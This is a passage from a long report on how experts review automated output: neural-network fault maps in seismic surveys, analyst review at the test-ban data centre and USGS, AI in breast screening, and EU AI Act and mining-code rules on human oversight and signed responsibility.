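The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the geologist checks 60 of the 360 sections and finds no errors, the error rate among the accepted sections is probably below 3/60, or 5%. That still allows up to 18 bad sections, though the exact limit is 16 because 60 is a sizeable part of 360. If there were 26 bad sections, a check of 60 would find no errors only about once in a hundred tries.

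The company's 100 reviews therefore cover the 40 least certain sections and 60 random ones. Reviewing the least certain sections fixes errors, but no number of those reviews can measure how many errors are left. The random reviews provide that measurement, which is why more than half the effort goes to sections that are probably fine.

The bound has limits that are easy to forget:

- It describes the average section. If sections are 25 metres apart, 18 neighbouring ones span 450 metres, enough to contain a whole fault through the tight layer. The company should check every section that crosses a critical part of the layer and use random sampling for the rest.
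- It assumes that the reviewer catches every error. A geologist who caught errors only as often as the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment (45.5%) could report a clean check with a true error rate of up to 11%. Drawing the section before opening the network's version should help.
- It covers only errors that the reviewer could recognise from the available information. If the network chose the wrong one of two explanations that fit equally well, the section would pass.

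The company also has to decide beforehand what counts as an error, such as a missing or invented fault in the tight layer. If the geologist finds one error in the 60, the bound rises to about 8%, and the kind of error can suggest where to look for others. For example, if the network missed a fault because it is a thrust, the company has reason to search all the accepted sections for thrusts.

### What happens to a correction

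The simplest correction is a local edit, in which the expert moves a line on the map without changing the network. Prompts to a network like GEM also change an answer but not the network. Either way, the expert has to fix the same mistake on the next survey. Dou and colleagues say in their review that research has barely begun on feeding corrections back so that knowledge accumulates between surveys.

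In active learning, the developer feeds corrections back by adding each new label to the training set and retraining the network. Retraining can spread a good correction across a whole survey, as happened with the redrawn Leeuwarden boundaries. It can also cause catastrophic forgetting, as fine-tuning did in the fault benchmark, so after each round the developer should retest the network on older surveys and recheck its calibration.

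Some training loops leave out the expert. FaultSSL, one of the fault methods in Carpentier's workflow, has a "teacher" network label new data and a "student" network learn from the teacher's most reliable predictions. This uses large amounts of unlabelled data, but a confident mistake by the teacher becomes a training example for the student. A company that retrained its network on its 360 accepted sections would have the same problem, which is a good reason to do the random check first.

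### When one expert's concept becomes training data

Suppose the geologist believes the region was compressed and therefore draws reverse faults when correcting the 40 uncertain sections. After retraining, the network draws reverse faults in the other sections too. It also becomes more confident, because breaks that used to have ambiguous labels now have consistent ones, so fewer of them reach the queue. If the same geologist does the random check, the sections will probably pass, since the network was trained on that geologist's corrections. If the region was actually stretched, nothing in the loop will reveal the error.

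Experts rarely undo this kind of commitment themselves. Whitehead and Curtis (2022), in *Modular interface for managing cognitive bias in experts*, describe how firmly the six experts in Rankey and Mitchell's 2003 experiment held to their first answers. The experts had traced the top of a buried reef in Canada using seismic data and two wells. They called the task fairly straightforward, though their answers differed widely in some places. Two of them changed nothing after receiving data from six more wells.

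More information does not necessarily make experts agree either. Whitehead and Curtis also describe a study for the proposed nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, in which seven experts judged the plausibility of five groundwater models. The organisers gave them training about biases, a month to prepare and time to discuss the models, but their judgements still differed markedly. A network trained on one expert's judgements would have learned only that person's view.

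Group elicitation can expose such differences, but Whitehead and Curtis say it takes a lot of time and is rarely practical in everyday interpretation. They propose short modules that make an interpreter stop at set points to do a specific task. The design is conceptual, and they point out that being aware of a bias doesn't always reduce its influence. Such a stop would fit well just before retraining, when the geologist could write down how the corrected faults formed and what would show that account to be wrong.

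A second expert would be a stronger safeguard, and could label ten of the 40 corrected sections without seeing the first expert's version, as well as do the random check. If the two experts disagree about which way the faults slope, the developer can train one network on each concept and keep both results. A withheld well can also serve as a check if it crosses something the two concepts predict differently. The developer should also store the original output and each change, with its author and reason, so that the company can reverse a correction that proves wrong.

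### How the choice of cases changes trust

The cases an expert sees also affect how much they trust the rest. Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues (2020) tested this in *In Automation We Trust* with 605 online workers, who believed they were training a computer to tell dog breeds apart. Each worker checked the computer's labels on 25 photos. Some saw only photos for which it reported low confidence, some only high-confidence ones, and others a mixture. After a ten-second pause for "training", everyone judged its labels on another 25 photos, drawn the same way for all groups.

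The computer was simulated and did not learn from the workers, but their earlier cases still made a difference. In the second round, workers who had seen only low-confidence cases changed 22% of its labels, compared with 11% for those who had seen only high-confidence cases and 17% or 18% for the groups that had seen a mixture. Average trust in the labels, on a seven-point scale, was 5.23 in the low-confidence group and 5.89 in the high-confidence group.

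Iuzzolino and colleagues worry that showing people only uncertain cases teaches them to distrust a system. But the simulation mislabeled roughly a fifth of photos, judging by the average confidence scores that drove it. The low-confidence group may therefore have changed about the right number of labels, and the high-confidence group may have accepted too many. The analysis counted changes without reporting whether they were correct, so it doesn't show which group trusted the computer appropriately.

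The equivalent for a geologist would be spending weeks on the 40 sections where a fault network did worst and then having to judge its other 360. Adding the 60 random sections would give the geologist a fairer picture of the network's performance. It might also counter the opposite drift, in which reviewers reject less over time, as the hospital radiologists did with flagged blood clots. The dog experiment took each worker five to ten minutes and had no real stakes, so it is weak evidence of how large either effect would be among geologists.

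## Observation of working systems in which experts check automatic output

Experiments on review last minutes or hours, with little at stake, but experts at earthquake agencies have checked software's output every day for decades. The agencies keep both the software's version and the corrected one, so researchers can count the changes. Breast screening programmes learn within a few years which women had cancer. Energy companies publish much less about how they check seismic interpretations.

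### Event review at the test-ban data centre

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not yet entered into force, would ban all nuclear explosions. Its organisation runs a worldwide network of sensors that send data to the International Data Centre in Vienna. Software there marks when a wave seems to reach a station, then groups arrivals at different stations into events, such as earthquakes and explosions. This is also an inverse problem, and the answer may not be unique, because arrivals from two small earthquakes can match those expected from a single event somewhere else.

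*25 Years of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasound Data Analysis at the CTBTO*, by Qorbani, Wang and colleagues, describes how the centre's analysts review the automatic results. The software issues lists of events one, four and six hours behind real time. Analysts check the six-hour list against the recordings, reject false events, and correct the arrival times, wave types and locations of the others. They then consider possible events that the main software missed, which separate programs called scanners suggest, and search the recordings by eye for more. Two further rounds of review check the remaining events for accuracy and consistency.

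Analysts can reject events the software proposes and add events it missed, but they follow fixed rules. An event enters the final bulletin only if at least three of the network's primary stations recorded it and the combined evidence reaches a set weight. From June 1999 to May 2023 the software proposed 1.27 million events. The analysts' list for that period has 945,000 events, and 760,000 met the stricter rules for the bulletin.

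The program that builds the six-hour list dates from the 1990s and is not a neural network, so the centre's records are evidence about experts checking automatic output in general.

### How much the analysts change

Analysts reject a large share of what the software proposes. Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness*, compared 587,407 events on the one-hour list with the analysts' list and found matches for only 41.63%. They counted two events as a match if the events were within 5 degrees (about 550 kilometres) and 60 seconds of each other and shared arrivals from at least two stations. Analysts start from the six-hour list, which draws on more stations, so they don't have to reject every unmatched event by hand.

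Analysts also add events. Wang, Bittner and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis and Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts*, used the identification number that each event keeps during processing to count 167,966 additions between January 2010 and November 2022, about 36 a day and 27% of the analysts' list. When they compared the automatic and analysts' lists statistically, the share was 36%. The abstract of the talk, *Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts* (2023), gives about 20%. Ali and Alamneh, in *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes*, estimate that scanning supplies about 17% of the final bulletin.

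These figures suggest that analysts reject roughly 40% to 52% of the 1.27 million events on the software's six-hour list. If analysts added between 20% and 36% of the 945,000 events on their own list, then between 605,000 and 756,000 came from the software. Some of the rejected events may be duplicates of real ones.

Most additions are small, but Wang and colleagues examined a larger one, a magnitude 4.4 event off central Chile. North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, measured 4.1 at the data centre, and the software detected it. The Chilean event was on the one-hour list but missing from the four-hour and six-hour lists, although those drew on more data. The software had given most of the event's arrivals the wrong wave type. At one of the stations, in Bolivia, it had correctly labelled only 130 of 1,913 arrivals (7%) of a common type from events in the same area, compared with 69% and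 63% at two other stations.

Even when the software finds an event, analysts often correct the details. Alamneh, Qorbani and colleagues counted the changes analysts made to arrivals at one class of station, the primary seismic arrays, in 2023 (*Assessment of the impact of interactive analysis*).

| What analysts did | Arrivals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the wave type | 117,024 | 32.8% |
| Re-estimated the wave's direction and speed | 79,835 | 28.8% |
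| Added an arrival by hand | 73,937 | 20.7% |
| Moved the arrival time by more than 2 seconds | 72,875 | 26.3% |
| Attached an unused arrival to an event | 68,569 | 19.2% |
| Removed an arrival from an event | 30,603 | 14.2% |

The percentages can't be added up because they imply three different totals, which the researchers don't define. The counts also don't show whether the changes were right.

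Analysts miss events too. *Perspectives of cross correlation in seismic monitoring at the International Data Centre* (2011) reports a search for aftershocks that compared recordings with those of known earthquakes. An experienced lead analyst checked 40 of the 71 candidates and confirmed 37 that the reviewed bulletin had missed. One of the remaining three was an earthquake already in the bulletin that the new method had misplaced by about 2,000 kilometres, and the analyst couldn't find signals for the other two. The analyst began with the candidates recorded by the most stations, so the success rate for the 31 left unchecked would probably have been lower.

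The reviewed list is therefore a good reference but not the ground truth. If analysts overlooked a real earthquake that the software found, Cohen's comparison would count it as a false event.

### Using the stations that recorded nothing

Review takes a lot of time. Qorbani and colleagues estimate that at least 20% of the work is more than the centre's analysts can handle, so the centre often brings in two outside helpers. Cohen and colleagues tested whether software could discard more false events before an analyst sees them.

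They started from how analysts reason. The software builds an event from the stations that detected something and ignores the rest. An analyst also asks which stations should have detected it. If five working stations each had an 80% chance of recording an event of that size at that location, the chance that all five would miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000. If none of them recorded it, the event is probably false.

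Cohen and colleagues turned this into a score that adds three parts:

log L = Σ_detected log π_s + Σ_not detected log(1 − π_s) + Σ_detected log g_s.

π_s is the probability that station s would detect the event, and g_s measures how well the arrival time and strength recorded there fit the event. The second sum is the evidence from stations that did not detect it. A simple classifier received the parts separately, so an analyst can see whether an event failed because of its timing or because too many stations missed it.

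They tested it on 61,658 events from a year kept out of training. They set each classifier to keep 95% of the events that analysts had accepted and measured what share of the false ones it removed. A version that used only depth, magnitude and counts of stations removed 30%, and adding the new scores raised this to 59%. A more complex classifier that also used the list of stations that detected each event removed 72%, but its decisions are harder to explain.

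If 10,000 automatic events had the same proportions as the full data set, about 4,160 would be real and 5,840 false. The simple classifier with the new scores would discard about 3,460 of the false events and 210 of the real ones. That would save a lot of work, but 210 real events are a lot to lose under a treaty meant to catch a single hidden explosion. Cohen and colleagues also kept location out of the final classifier's inputs, because a country planning a secret test could exploit a rule that made events in some places easier to dismiss.

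A geologist uses missing evidence in the same way when rejecting a fault that displaces no layers.

### What a before-and-after comparison leaves open

In January 2018 the data centre gave its analysts a second scanner, NET-VISA, which uses a probability model to suggest events that the main software missed. It learns many of its probabilities from the analysts' own list. *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA*, by Ali, Qorbani and colleagues, compares three periods of 1,200 days, two before the change and one after. It reports a 4.6% increase in events on the analysts' list, about 7 more a day, and a 17.9% increase in events found by scanning.

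The researchers attribute the increase to the new scanner. That's plausible, since the main software's own list shrank slightly in the same period, which they attribute to fewer earthquakes. But the network of stations had been growing for years, and analysts may have searched harder with a new tool or accepted weaker events once a program had suggested them. The comparison can't separate these causes because no group of analysts worked without the scanner during the same period.

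The centre could run a stronger test by showing analysts the scanner's suggestions only on randomly chosen days, so that differences in earthquake activity and station coverage average out. It could also add a few simulated events to the recordings to estimate how many real ones analysts miss, and a few false suggestions to estimate how many they wrongly accept.

The same problem affects how we read the 27% of events that analysts add. The software's list would be incomplete without them, but analysts knew that a scanning step would follow, and the software's designers may have set it to miss weak events to produce fewer false ones. If the centre removed the analysts, it would probably change the software's settings too. The figure therefore doesn't show how much worse a bulletin designed to be fully automatic would be.

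### Neural networks at earthquake agencies

The US National Earthquake Information Center, part of the US Geological Survey (USGS), processes about 30,000 earthquakes a year. USGS's *Improving Earthquake Monitoring with Deep Learning* (2021) describes how the centre's system works. A conventional detector looks for sudden increases in ground motion, and software groups these detections into earthquakes and estimates their locations and magnitudes. Wind, cars and trains can also set off the detector, so the software sometimes groups unrelated signals into a false event. Seismologists correct the arrival times and remove false events before the centre distributes the results.

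The center's researchers trained three networks on about 1.3 million arrivals from 136,716 earthquakes. One refines the arrival time, another identifies the type of wave and the third estimates the distance to the earthquake. The typical error in arrival time was 0.57 seconds. The networks got the wave type right 92.8% of the time and the distance 82.4%. The researchers kept the conventional detector and fed the networks' results into the software that groups arrivals into earthquakes.

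USGS ran a copy of its earthquake monitoring system with the neural networks alongside the working one. The copy made fewer false combinations, found slightly more earthquakes and located them more accurately. *Leveraging deep learning in global 24/7 real-time earthquake monitoring* (Yeck, Patton and colleagues, 2021) reports the same benefits. This design is better than a before-and-after comparison because both systems received the same earthquakes. But USGS inferred that seismologists would have less to fix and did not report how much time the seismologists saved. The networks were also weaker on very large earthquakes, which are rare in the training data, so conventional detection may work better for the events that matter most to the public.

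*NEIC Developments* (Patton, 2024) reports that by 2024 the center had a framework for running machine-learning models in its operations and was building new web pages where analysts can correct arrivals and review the catalogue.

In Southern California, neural networks now prepare small events before analysts review them. Tepp, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *Improvements from incorporating machine learning algorithms into near real-time operational post-processing* that PhaseNet marks two to three times as many arrivals as the older method. Another program examines signals that the real-time system couldn't combine into an event. When those signals contain a real event, the program finds it 65% to 70% of the time, with false events at around 5%. Analysts still have to find the events it misses. Tepp, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Updates and Evaluations of the Southern California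 Regional Earthquake Catalog* that the region's catalogue, which now has over a million events, is still manually reviewed after about three years of machine learning in the workflow.

Researchers also use neural networks to build earthquake catalogues much larger than those agencies publish. Chung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Variability in Performance of a Machine-Learning Seismicity Catalog*, point out that nobody has fully evaluated how well these catalogues detect earthquakes. A larger catalogue could contain more real earthquakes, more false ones, or both.

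Earthquake early warnings have to arrive before the shaking, so people can only correct them afterwards. On 4 December 2025 ShakeAlert, the USGS early warning system, sent phones an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that never happened. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) attributes the false alert to a combination of issues. A USGS official explained in FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025) that staff on watch around the clock checked the data and had the event removed. A company choosing a CO2 store has months to decide, so it can review the interpretation before it does.

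### Company practice in seismic interpretation

Energy companies and their software suppliers often say how fast their tools are. In 2023, for example, Reuters reported that Shell would use SparkCognition software that could shorten exploration from nine months to less than nine days. Such figures come from companies with something to sell or promote, and they don't show that the results are right.

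Reported speedups can also leave out review. Going from nine months to nine days makes the work 30 times as fast. If geologists then need three months to check the output, the whole job takes about 99 days instead of 270, which is 2.7 times as fast. That would still be valuable, but measuring it requires timing the whole job, including the corrections.

Independent measurements are harder to find. The team that built GEM also counted the interactions per fault. Carpentier's team reported how little they had to label in the Dutch geothermal workflow but didn't time the workflow against conventional interpretation. Neither project had a comparison group of interpreters working on the same survey without a network.

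Direct observation of practitioners is also rare. Ferreira and Monteiro (2020), in *Do ML Experts Discuss Explainability for AI Systems?*, analysed two meetings at IBM's research laboratory in Rio de Janeiro about a machine-learning tool for seismic interpretation. Oil and gas companies were already using the tool in research projects. Eleven people took part, including seven developers and two machine-learning researchers. Only one attended as an expert on seismic data, and that person belonged to the technical team, not to an energy company. The study therefore shows how developers discuss such a tool but not how interpreters check its output.

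According to Ferreira and Monteiro, interpreters first interpret the data alone, then discuss their results informally and in meetings, and their biases and reputations become part of the final interpretation. A company may therefore have a record of the one agreed map but not of who changed what.

A company could copy the test-ban centre's method cheaply. It would keep the network's original map, number every fault on it, and record which faults reviewers accepted, moved or deleted and which they added. After a few surveys it could report what share of the network's faults its reviewers change. If that share fell, the company couldn't tell from the records whether reviewers were still checking carefully, as with the hospital radiologists and blood clots. To find out, it would need to test them on cases where the correct answer is known.

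### Predictions and drilled wells

Companies already drill wells, which provide the closest thing to a known answer. For a fair test, the company must write down its predictions before drilling, such as the depth, thickness and porosity of the sandstone and whether the well will cross a fault. Otherwise people may adjust the interpretation afterwards and remember it as having been right. The company should record the network's original prediction and the reviewer's corrected version separately, because a single agreed prediction can't show whether the review helped.

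Older wells can also test the network if the developer withholds them from training, as GEM's developers did in the F3 and Delft surveys. A match with wells used in training shows only that the network has learned those wells. A withheld well close to a training well is an easy test because the rock may hardly change between them.

Even in a fair comparison, ten wells are too few to tell a well-calibrated network from a badly overconfident one. If a network gives a sandstone bed an 80% chance of being present at each of ten independent sites, the company would expect to find it at eight. If the true chance is only 60%, the company would still find the bed at eight or more sites about 17% of the time. If 80% is correct, the company would find the bed at six or fewer sites about 12% of the time.

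Companies also choose where to drill, which distorts the result. Suppose porosity at 20 possible sites averages 18%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and a method's prediction errors have the same standard deviation. The highest of the 20 predictions will average about 26%, but porosity at that site will average about 22%. A company that drilled only that site would conclude that the method overestimates porosity by 4 points, although its errors average zero across all the sites. A network that returned the exact posterior mean would avoid this, but only where its training set matched the area.

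The selection also hides errors in the other direction. If the network wrongly marks a fault through the tight layer at a good site, the company may go elsewhere and never learn that the fault wasn't there. The wells it does drill can reveal only faults the network missed, and only those they cross. A successful well is also weak support for the whole interpretation, because finding the sandstone at the predicted depth confirms that depth but gives little evidence of whether a fault two kilometres away seals.

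### Two ways of dividing the work in breast screening

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram separately, and a group discusses doubtful cases and decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. A biopsy then shows whether she has cancer. Two large studies changed this routine in different ways.

PRAIM, which Eisemann and colleagues published in 2025, followed 463,094 women at 12 German screening sites, where 119 radiologists could choose whether to use AI. The software labelled images it rated normal with high confidence, and radiologists still read them. When a radiologist judged an image unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" feature marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again, though the radiologist could decline.

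In the group read with AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and called back about the same share of women. The safety net appeared in 3,959 examinations. Radiologists accepted it in 1,077 of them, and 204 of those women had cancers that the radiologists had initially passed over. Radiologists also sent some images that the software had labelled normal for further discussion, which led to 20 cancer diagnoses.

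However, radiologists decided when to use the software, so women were not randomly assigned to the groups. The researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, but they could only adjust for differences they had measured.

MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. The trial's main result, published in 2026, concerned interval cancers, which appear between a normal screening and the next one. Counting them is the closest one can get to counting the errors that everybody missed.

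| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The top of that range was below 1.2, the limit set in advance for counting AI as no worse. The result doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers, and some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused harm. But the women in the two groups were comparable from the start, so the differences can be attributed to how the work was divided.

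### What carries over to the subsurface

The safety net is the easiest part to copy. A geologist could interpret a critical section alone, and the software would then show only the faults it rated highly probable but the geologist had left out.

The results themselves apply less well to fault interpretation. In both studies a radiologist read every mammogram, so neither tested a scheme in which a company accepts most of a network's sections without review. The software had also been trained on many mammograms with known outcomes, and it read the same kind of images in the studies. Fault-detection networks are usually used on new geology, and many were trained on synthetic images or disputed labels.

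The biggest difference is in how errors are discovered. In MASAI's AI group alone, biopsies and follow-up confirmed 420 cancers, enough to compare two ways of working. A storage company may drill a handful of wells and never test its interpretation of the rock between them. The top performance level in Steinmetz and colleagues' proposed scorecard for AI systems requires developers to measure how well users do their own task with the system. MASAI measured this directly. A company could measure it for fault maps on synthetic ground, or in old oil fields with dozens of wells, but it would be assuming that reviewers perform equally well at a new site.

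The nearest underground equivalent of an interval cancer is a repeat survey that shows CO2 beyond a fault interpreted as a seal. The survey would expose the error, but only after the company had started injecting.

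## Rules on who must review and who answers for the result

If CO2 escapes through a fault that a network missed, someone has to answer for the interpretation. Rules can specify who that is and what they should have checked beforehand, but a rule is not evidence that those checks catch errors.

### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires human oversight only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. A network that draws faults on seismic images is probably not one of them.

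A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that already needs an independent safety assessment, as many medical devices do. Software that reconstructs brain scans could easily qualify. A system can also be high-risk because the Act lists its use. National Law Review (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples.

The infrastructure entry is the closest to geophysics. It covers safety components used to manage and operate, for example, water, gas, heating or electricity supply. A company choosing a CO2 storage site isn't operating anything yet, and the entry doesn't name CO2 storage. Software that detects small earthquakes and responds by shutting down a geothermal plant that heats homes would be much closer to the wording.

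The Act also exempts some listed systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment. A system that drafts fault maps for a geologist to review would arguably qualify. Oddly, the more a company relies on its geologist to make the decision, the stronger its case that the Act's rules on human oversight don't apply.

The European Commission has issued draft guidelines on what counts as high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026). The final version could change this reading.

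High-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that an amending law postponed them when it took effect on 27 July. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those on the list, and on 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products (also Leaseurope, 2026). Nobody has yet had to comply with Article 14, so there is no enforcement record to judge it by.

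### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that supply high-risk systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Providers can build in safeguards or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to take.

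The left column of this table lists what the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The right column applies each item to seismic work and is not part of the law.

| The overseer must be able to | For a fault map, this could mean |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for malfunctions | Knowing that the network trained only on normal faults, and checking compressed rock with extra care |
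| Remain aware of automation bias | Drawing a critical section before opening the network's version |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing whether 0.7 is a calibrated probability or a raw score |
| Decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it | Deleting a fault without needing a manager's permission |
| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | Little, for a finished map; for monitoring software, halting injection without damaging the well |

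The item on automation bias requires only that overseers can stay aware of the bias, but in the chest X-ray experiment a warning didn't stop clinicians from following wrong advice.

The item on interpretation doesn't deal with ambiguity, because nothing in Article 14 requires a system to show the alternatives.

The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must confirm it separately, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. The equivalent for a critical fault would be to have two geologists review it independently, which the experiments on interpreters support.

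According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, an unofficial guide, Article 26(2) also requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The guide recommends testing explanations on the people who will do the overseeing, and logging every override.

### The person who signs a resource estimate

Mining companies have worked for decades under a different kind of rule, which requires a named professional to take responsibility for a mineral resource estimate. The estimate states how much ore a deposit contains and how rich it is, and geologists infer both from a limited number of drill holes. The rule exists because investors can't check the estimate themselves.

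Canada's rule, National Instrument 43-101 (NI 43-101), took effect in 2001. It followed the collapse of Bre-X, a company whose reported huge gold discovery in Indonesia was based on drill samples to which someone had added gold. The Canadian rule calls the responsible professional a qualified person. The Australasian equivalent, the Joint Ore Reserves Committee's JORC Code, uses the term Competent Person.

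Under JORC (2012), the edition in force, the company's board is responsible for a public report, but the report must be based on documents that a Competent Person signed and either prepared or directed. The company must name that person and obtain their written consent to the form and context in which the findings appear. A Competent Person must have at least five years' relevant experience and belong to a professional body that can suspend or expel its members.

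The consent requirement works as a veto, because the company can't properly publish without consent. An overseer under Article 14 must be able to override the system, but the article doesn't require the result to carry the overseer's name, and it doesn't put their professional standing at risk.

A company planning a CO2 store couldn't simply adopt the same system. The JORC Code covers solid minerals, and oil and gas companies report their reserves under separate rules. The code also governs how companies report estimates, not how geologists make them. The committee warns that "JORC compliant" describes the manner of reporting and does not mean that an estimate is right.

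Neither the 2012 code nor the Canadian rule, last substantially amended in 2011, mentions machine learning, so a Competent Person is free to use a neural network. Under the JORC checklist, the Competent Person has to describe the software and its settings if a computer helped to make the estimate. The checklist also covers how alternative geological interpretations would affect the estimate, which is closer to the problem of non-uniqueness than anything in Article 14. When first reporting on a significant project, the Competent Person must discuss each relevant checklist item or explain why they have not.

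Both rules are under revision. The committee received over 8,200 comments on a 2024 draft, and according to its latest updates (JORC, 2026), a new edition still has to go through a stock exchange consultation and a transition period. Canadian regulators proposed replacing their rule in June 2025, and slides published by MMSA (2025), a US mining society, put final publication in 2026 or 2027. The regulators had probably not replaced the rule by May 2026, when they proposed a small wording change to it in the Canadian Securities Administrators' *Proposed Amendments to National Instrument 43-101 Standards of Disclosure for Mineral Projects* (2026). Their summary of the planned replacement doesn't mention machine learning.

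### Signing for a network's work

The 2024 draft of the JORC Code (JORC, 2024) makes a Competent Person who signs alone accountable for all the documentation. It also forbids Competent Persons from taking responsibility for parts of a report outside their relevant experience. According to *Latest updates to the next version of the JORC Code* (2025), by the law firm Allens, the 2025 draft lets them use specialists' work if they have a reasonable basis for doing so, but they shouldn't accept it blindly.

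It would be strange to hold a network's output to a lower standard than a specialist's work, even though a network has no reputation to lose. In *Machine Learning Based Systems Application to Mineral Resource Estimation*, Kapageridis, Sinatkas and colleagues (2024) argue that few Competent Persons could currently meet that standard. They report that several resource estimates in the past decade relied partly on machine learning. Suppliers protect the details of their software, its automation leaves users little control, and the people who sign an estimate may be unable to explain its assumptions.

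That view comes from a presentation, and the presenters offer no survey of how many Competent Persons understand these tools. They reasonably recommend that suppliers disclose more about how the software works, give users more control, and explain how it calculates any measure of confidence. A signer would also need to know whether anyone had checked that measure against known answers, which researchers rarely do for fault networks.

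The 2012 code has another weakness when data allow several answers. Its transparency principle protects readers from the omission of important information "that is known to the Competent Person". If that person accepts a network's single answer without looking for another, they have omitted nothing they knew. The checklist item on alternative interpretations partly closes this gap, but a short reply saying that nobody found any alternatives could satisfy it without much work.

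### Whether a named signature improves the result

Canadian regulators have some evidence on this from reviewing companies' filings. The Canadian Securities Administrators' *CSA Notice and Request for Comment* (2025) describes inadequate disclosure of data verification at every stage of mining projects. Many qualified persons checked only the exploration and drilling data and not, for example, the metallurgy. The current rule lets a qualified person postpone a site visit because of the weather. Companies rarely used this option, and some that did failed to refile their reports as the rule required.

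The regulators also reviewed how companies disclosed resource estimates. They reported several deficiencies in 2020 and say disclosure has generally improved since. That is encouraging, but it is their own assessment, and it covers how well companies explain their estimates, not how accurate the estimates are. A stronger test would compare old estimates with what the mines later produced.

The planned Canadian rule would require a visit before a report is filed and a description of the data verification behind each part of the report, and it would no longer allow disclaimers about technical information. The verification requirement could be useful for a network's output if regulators took it to include the training labels, but the notice doesn't discuss that case.

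The experience requirement also does not guarantee good judgement. In the 2007 experiment with 412 interpretations, years of experience made no difference. The JORC Code leaves much of the decision about competence to the individual, who should be satisfied that they could demonstrate it to their peers.

### Records of the review

Medical-device regulators have emphasized testing more than signed reviews. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration, Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. One is that, where a person is involved, developers should focus on how well the person and the model perform together, not on the model alone. The Swedish breast screening trial measured this combined performance. The principles are for developers and don't require a radiologist to document each review.

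In British Columbia, the body that licenses geoscientists requires them to check their work under a written process, document the checks and keep project records for at least ten years. High-risk work also needs a documented review by a professional who wasn't involved in preparing it. These duties are general, so they should apply to a map whether a person or a neural network drew it.

In mining, JORC's draft guidance notes (2024), issued with its draft code, require the company and the Competent Person to keep evidence of written consent. A consent form shows who agreed to a report, but not which faults that person changed or whether they considered a second explanation. The test-ban data centre keeps both the automatic and the corrected versions, which is much more informative.

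The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Evidence about whether a fault sealed a CO2 store may take decades to arrive, so a company that kept the logs only for the legal minimum could delete them long before then.

### The case against oversight duties

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policies that require human oversight of such systems in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people can't perform the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies therefore create a false sense of security, make faulty algorithms seem acceptable, and help suppliers and agencies avoid accountability. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls an overseer who takes the blame for a system they barely control a "moral crumple zone", after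 the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

Others have applied similar criticism to the AI Act. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a complaint that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea". *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that more accurate systems are harder to supervise because people trust them more and notice fewer failures. The post overstates its case when it claims that Article 14 doesn't acknowledge such problems. The article names automation bias, but offers no way to reduce it beyond awareness.

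Green's criticism applies only partly to geology. Government officials who check a risk score may have little information that the algorithm lacks, whereas a geologist often knows things that the network doesn't. His point about blame applies more directly. Suppose a storage company gives its geologist one 40-hour week to approve a network's interpretation of all 400 sections in a survey, which allows six minutes per section. In the North Sea trial, the group asked to summarise the geological history took a median of 22.5 minutes on one section. At that pace the survey would take 150 hours, or nearly four weeks. Neighbouring sections are similar, so the real figure would be lower, but the geologist's approval would still imply much more checking than the week allowed.

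Defenders of oversight can reply that this duty is badly designed, and that rules can specify competence, time and authority. Existing rules already cover competence and authority. The JORC Code sets a minimum level of experience and requires the expert's consent before publication, and Article 26 of the AI Act requires both competence and authority. Neither sets a minimum time for review, though Article 26 also requires support, which could be read to include time.

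Green would go further and require institutions to show that their proposed form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, then submit that evidence to public review. A storage regulator could similarly have the company's reviewers check a network's output on synthetic sections, some with deliberate errors, under the time limits of the real job. The regulator could then see whether the reviewers correct more errors than they introduce, which it can't tell from their qualifications.

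When two explanations fit the data equally well, even a competent reviewer with enough time and the power to refuse would have to guess if the form allowed only one answer. The rule would need to let the reviewer sign a statement that both explanations fit and that the company needs more data to choose between them.
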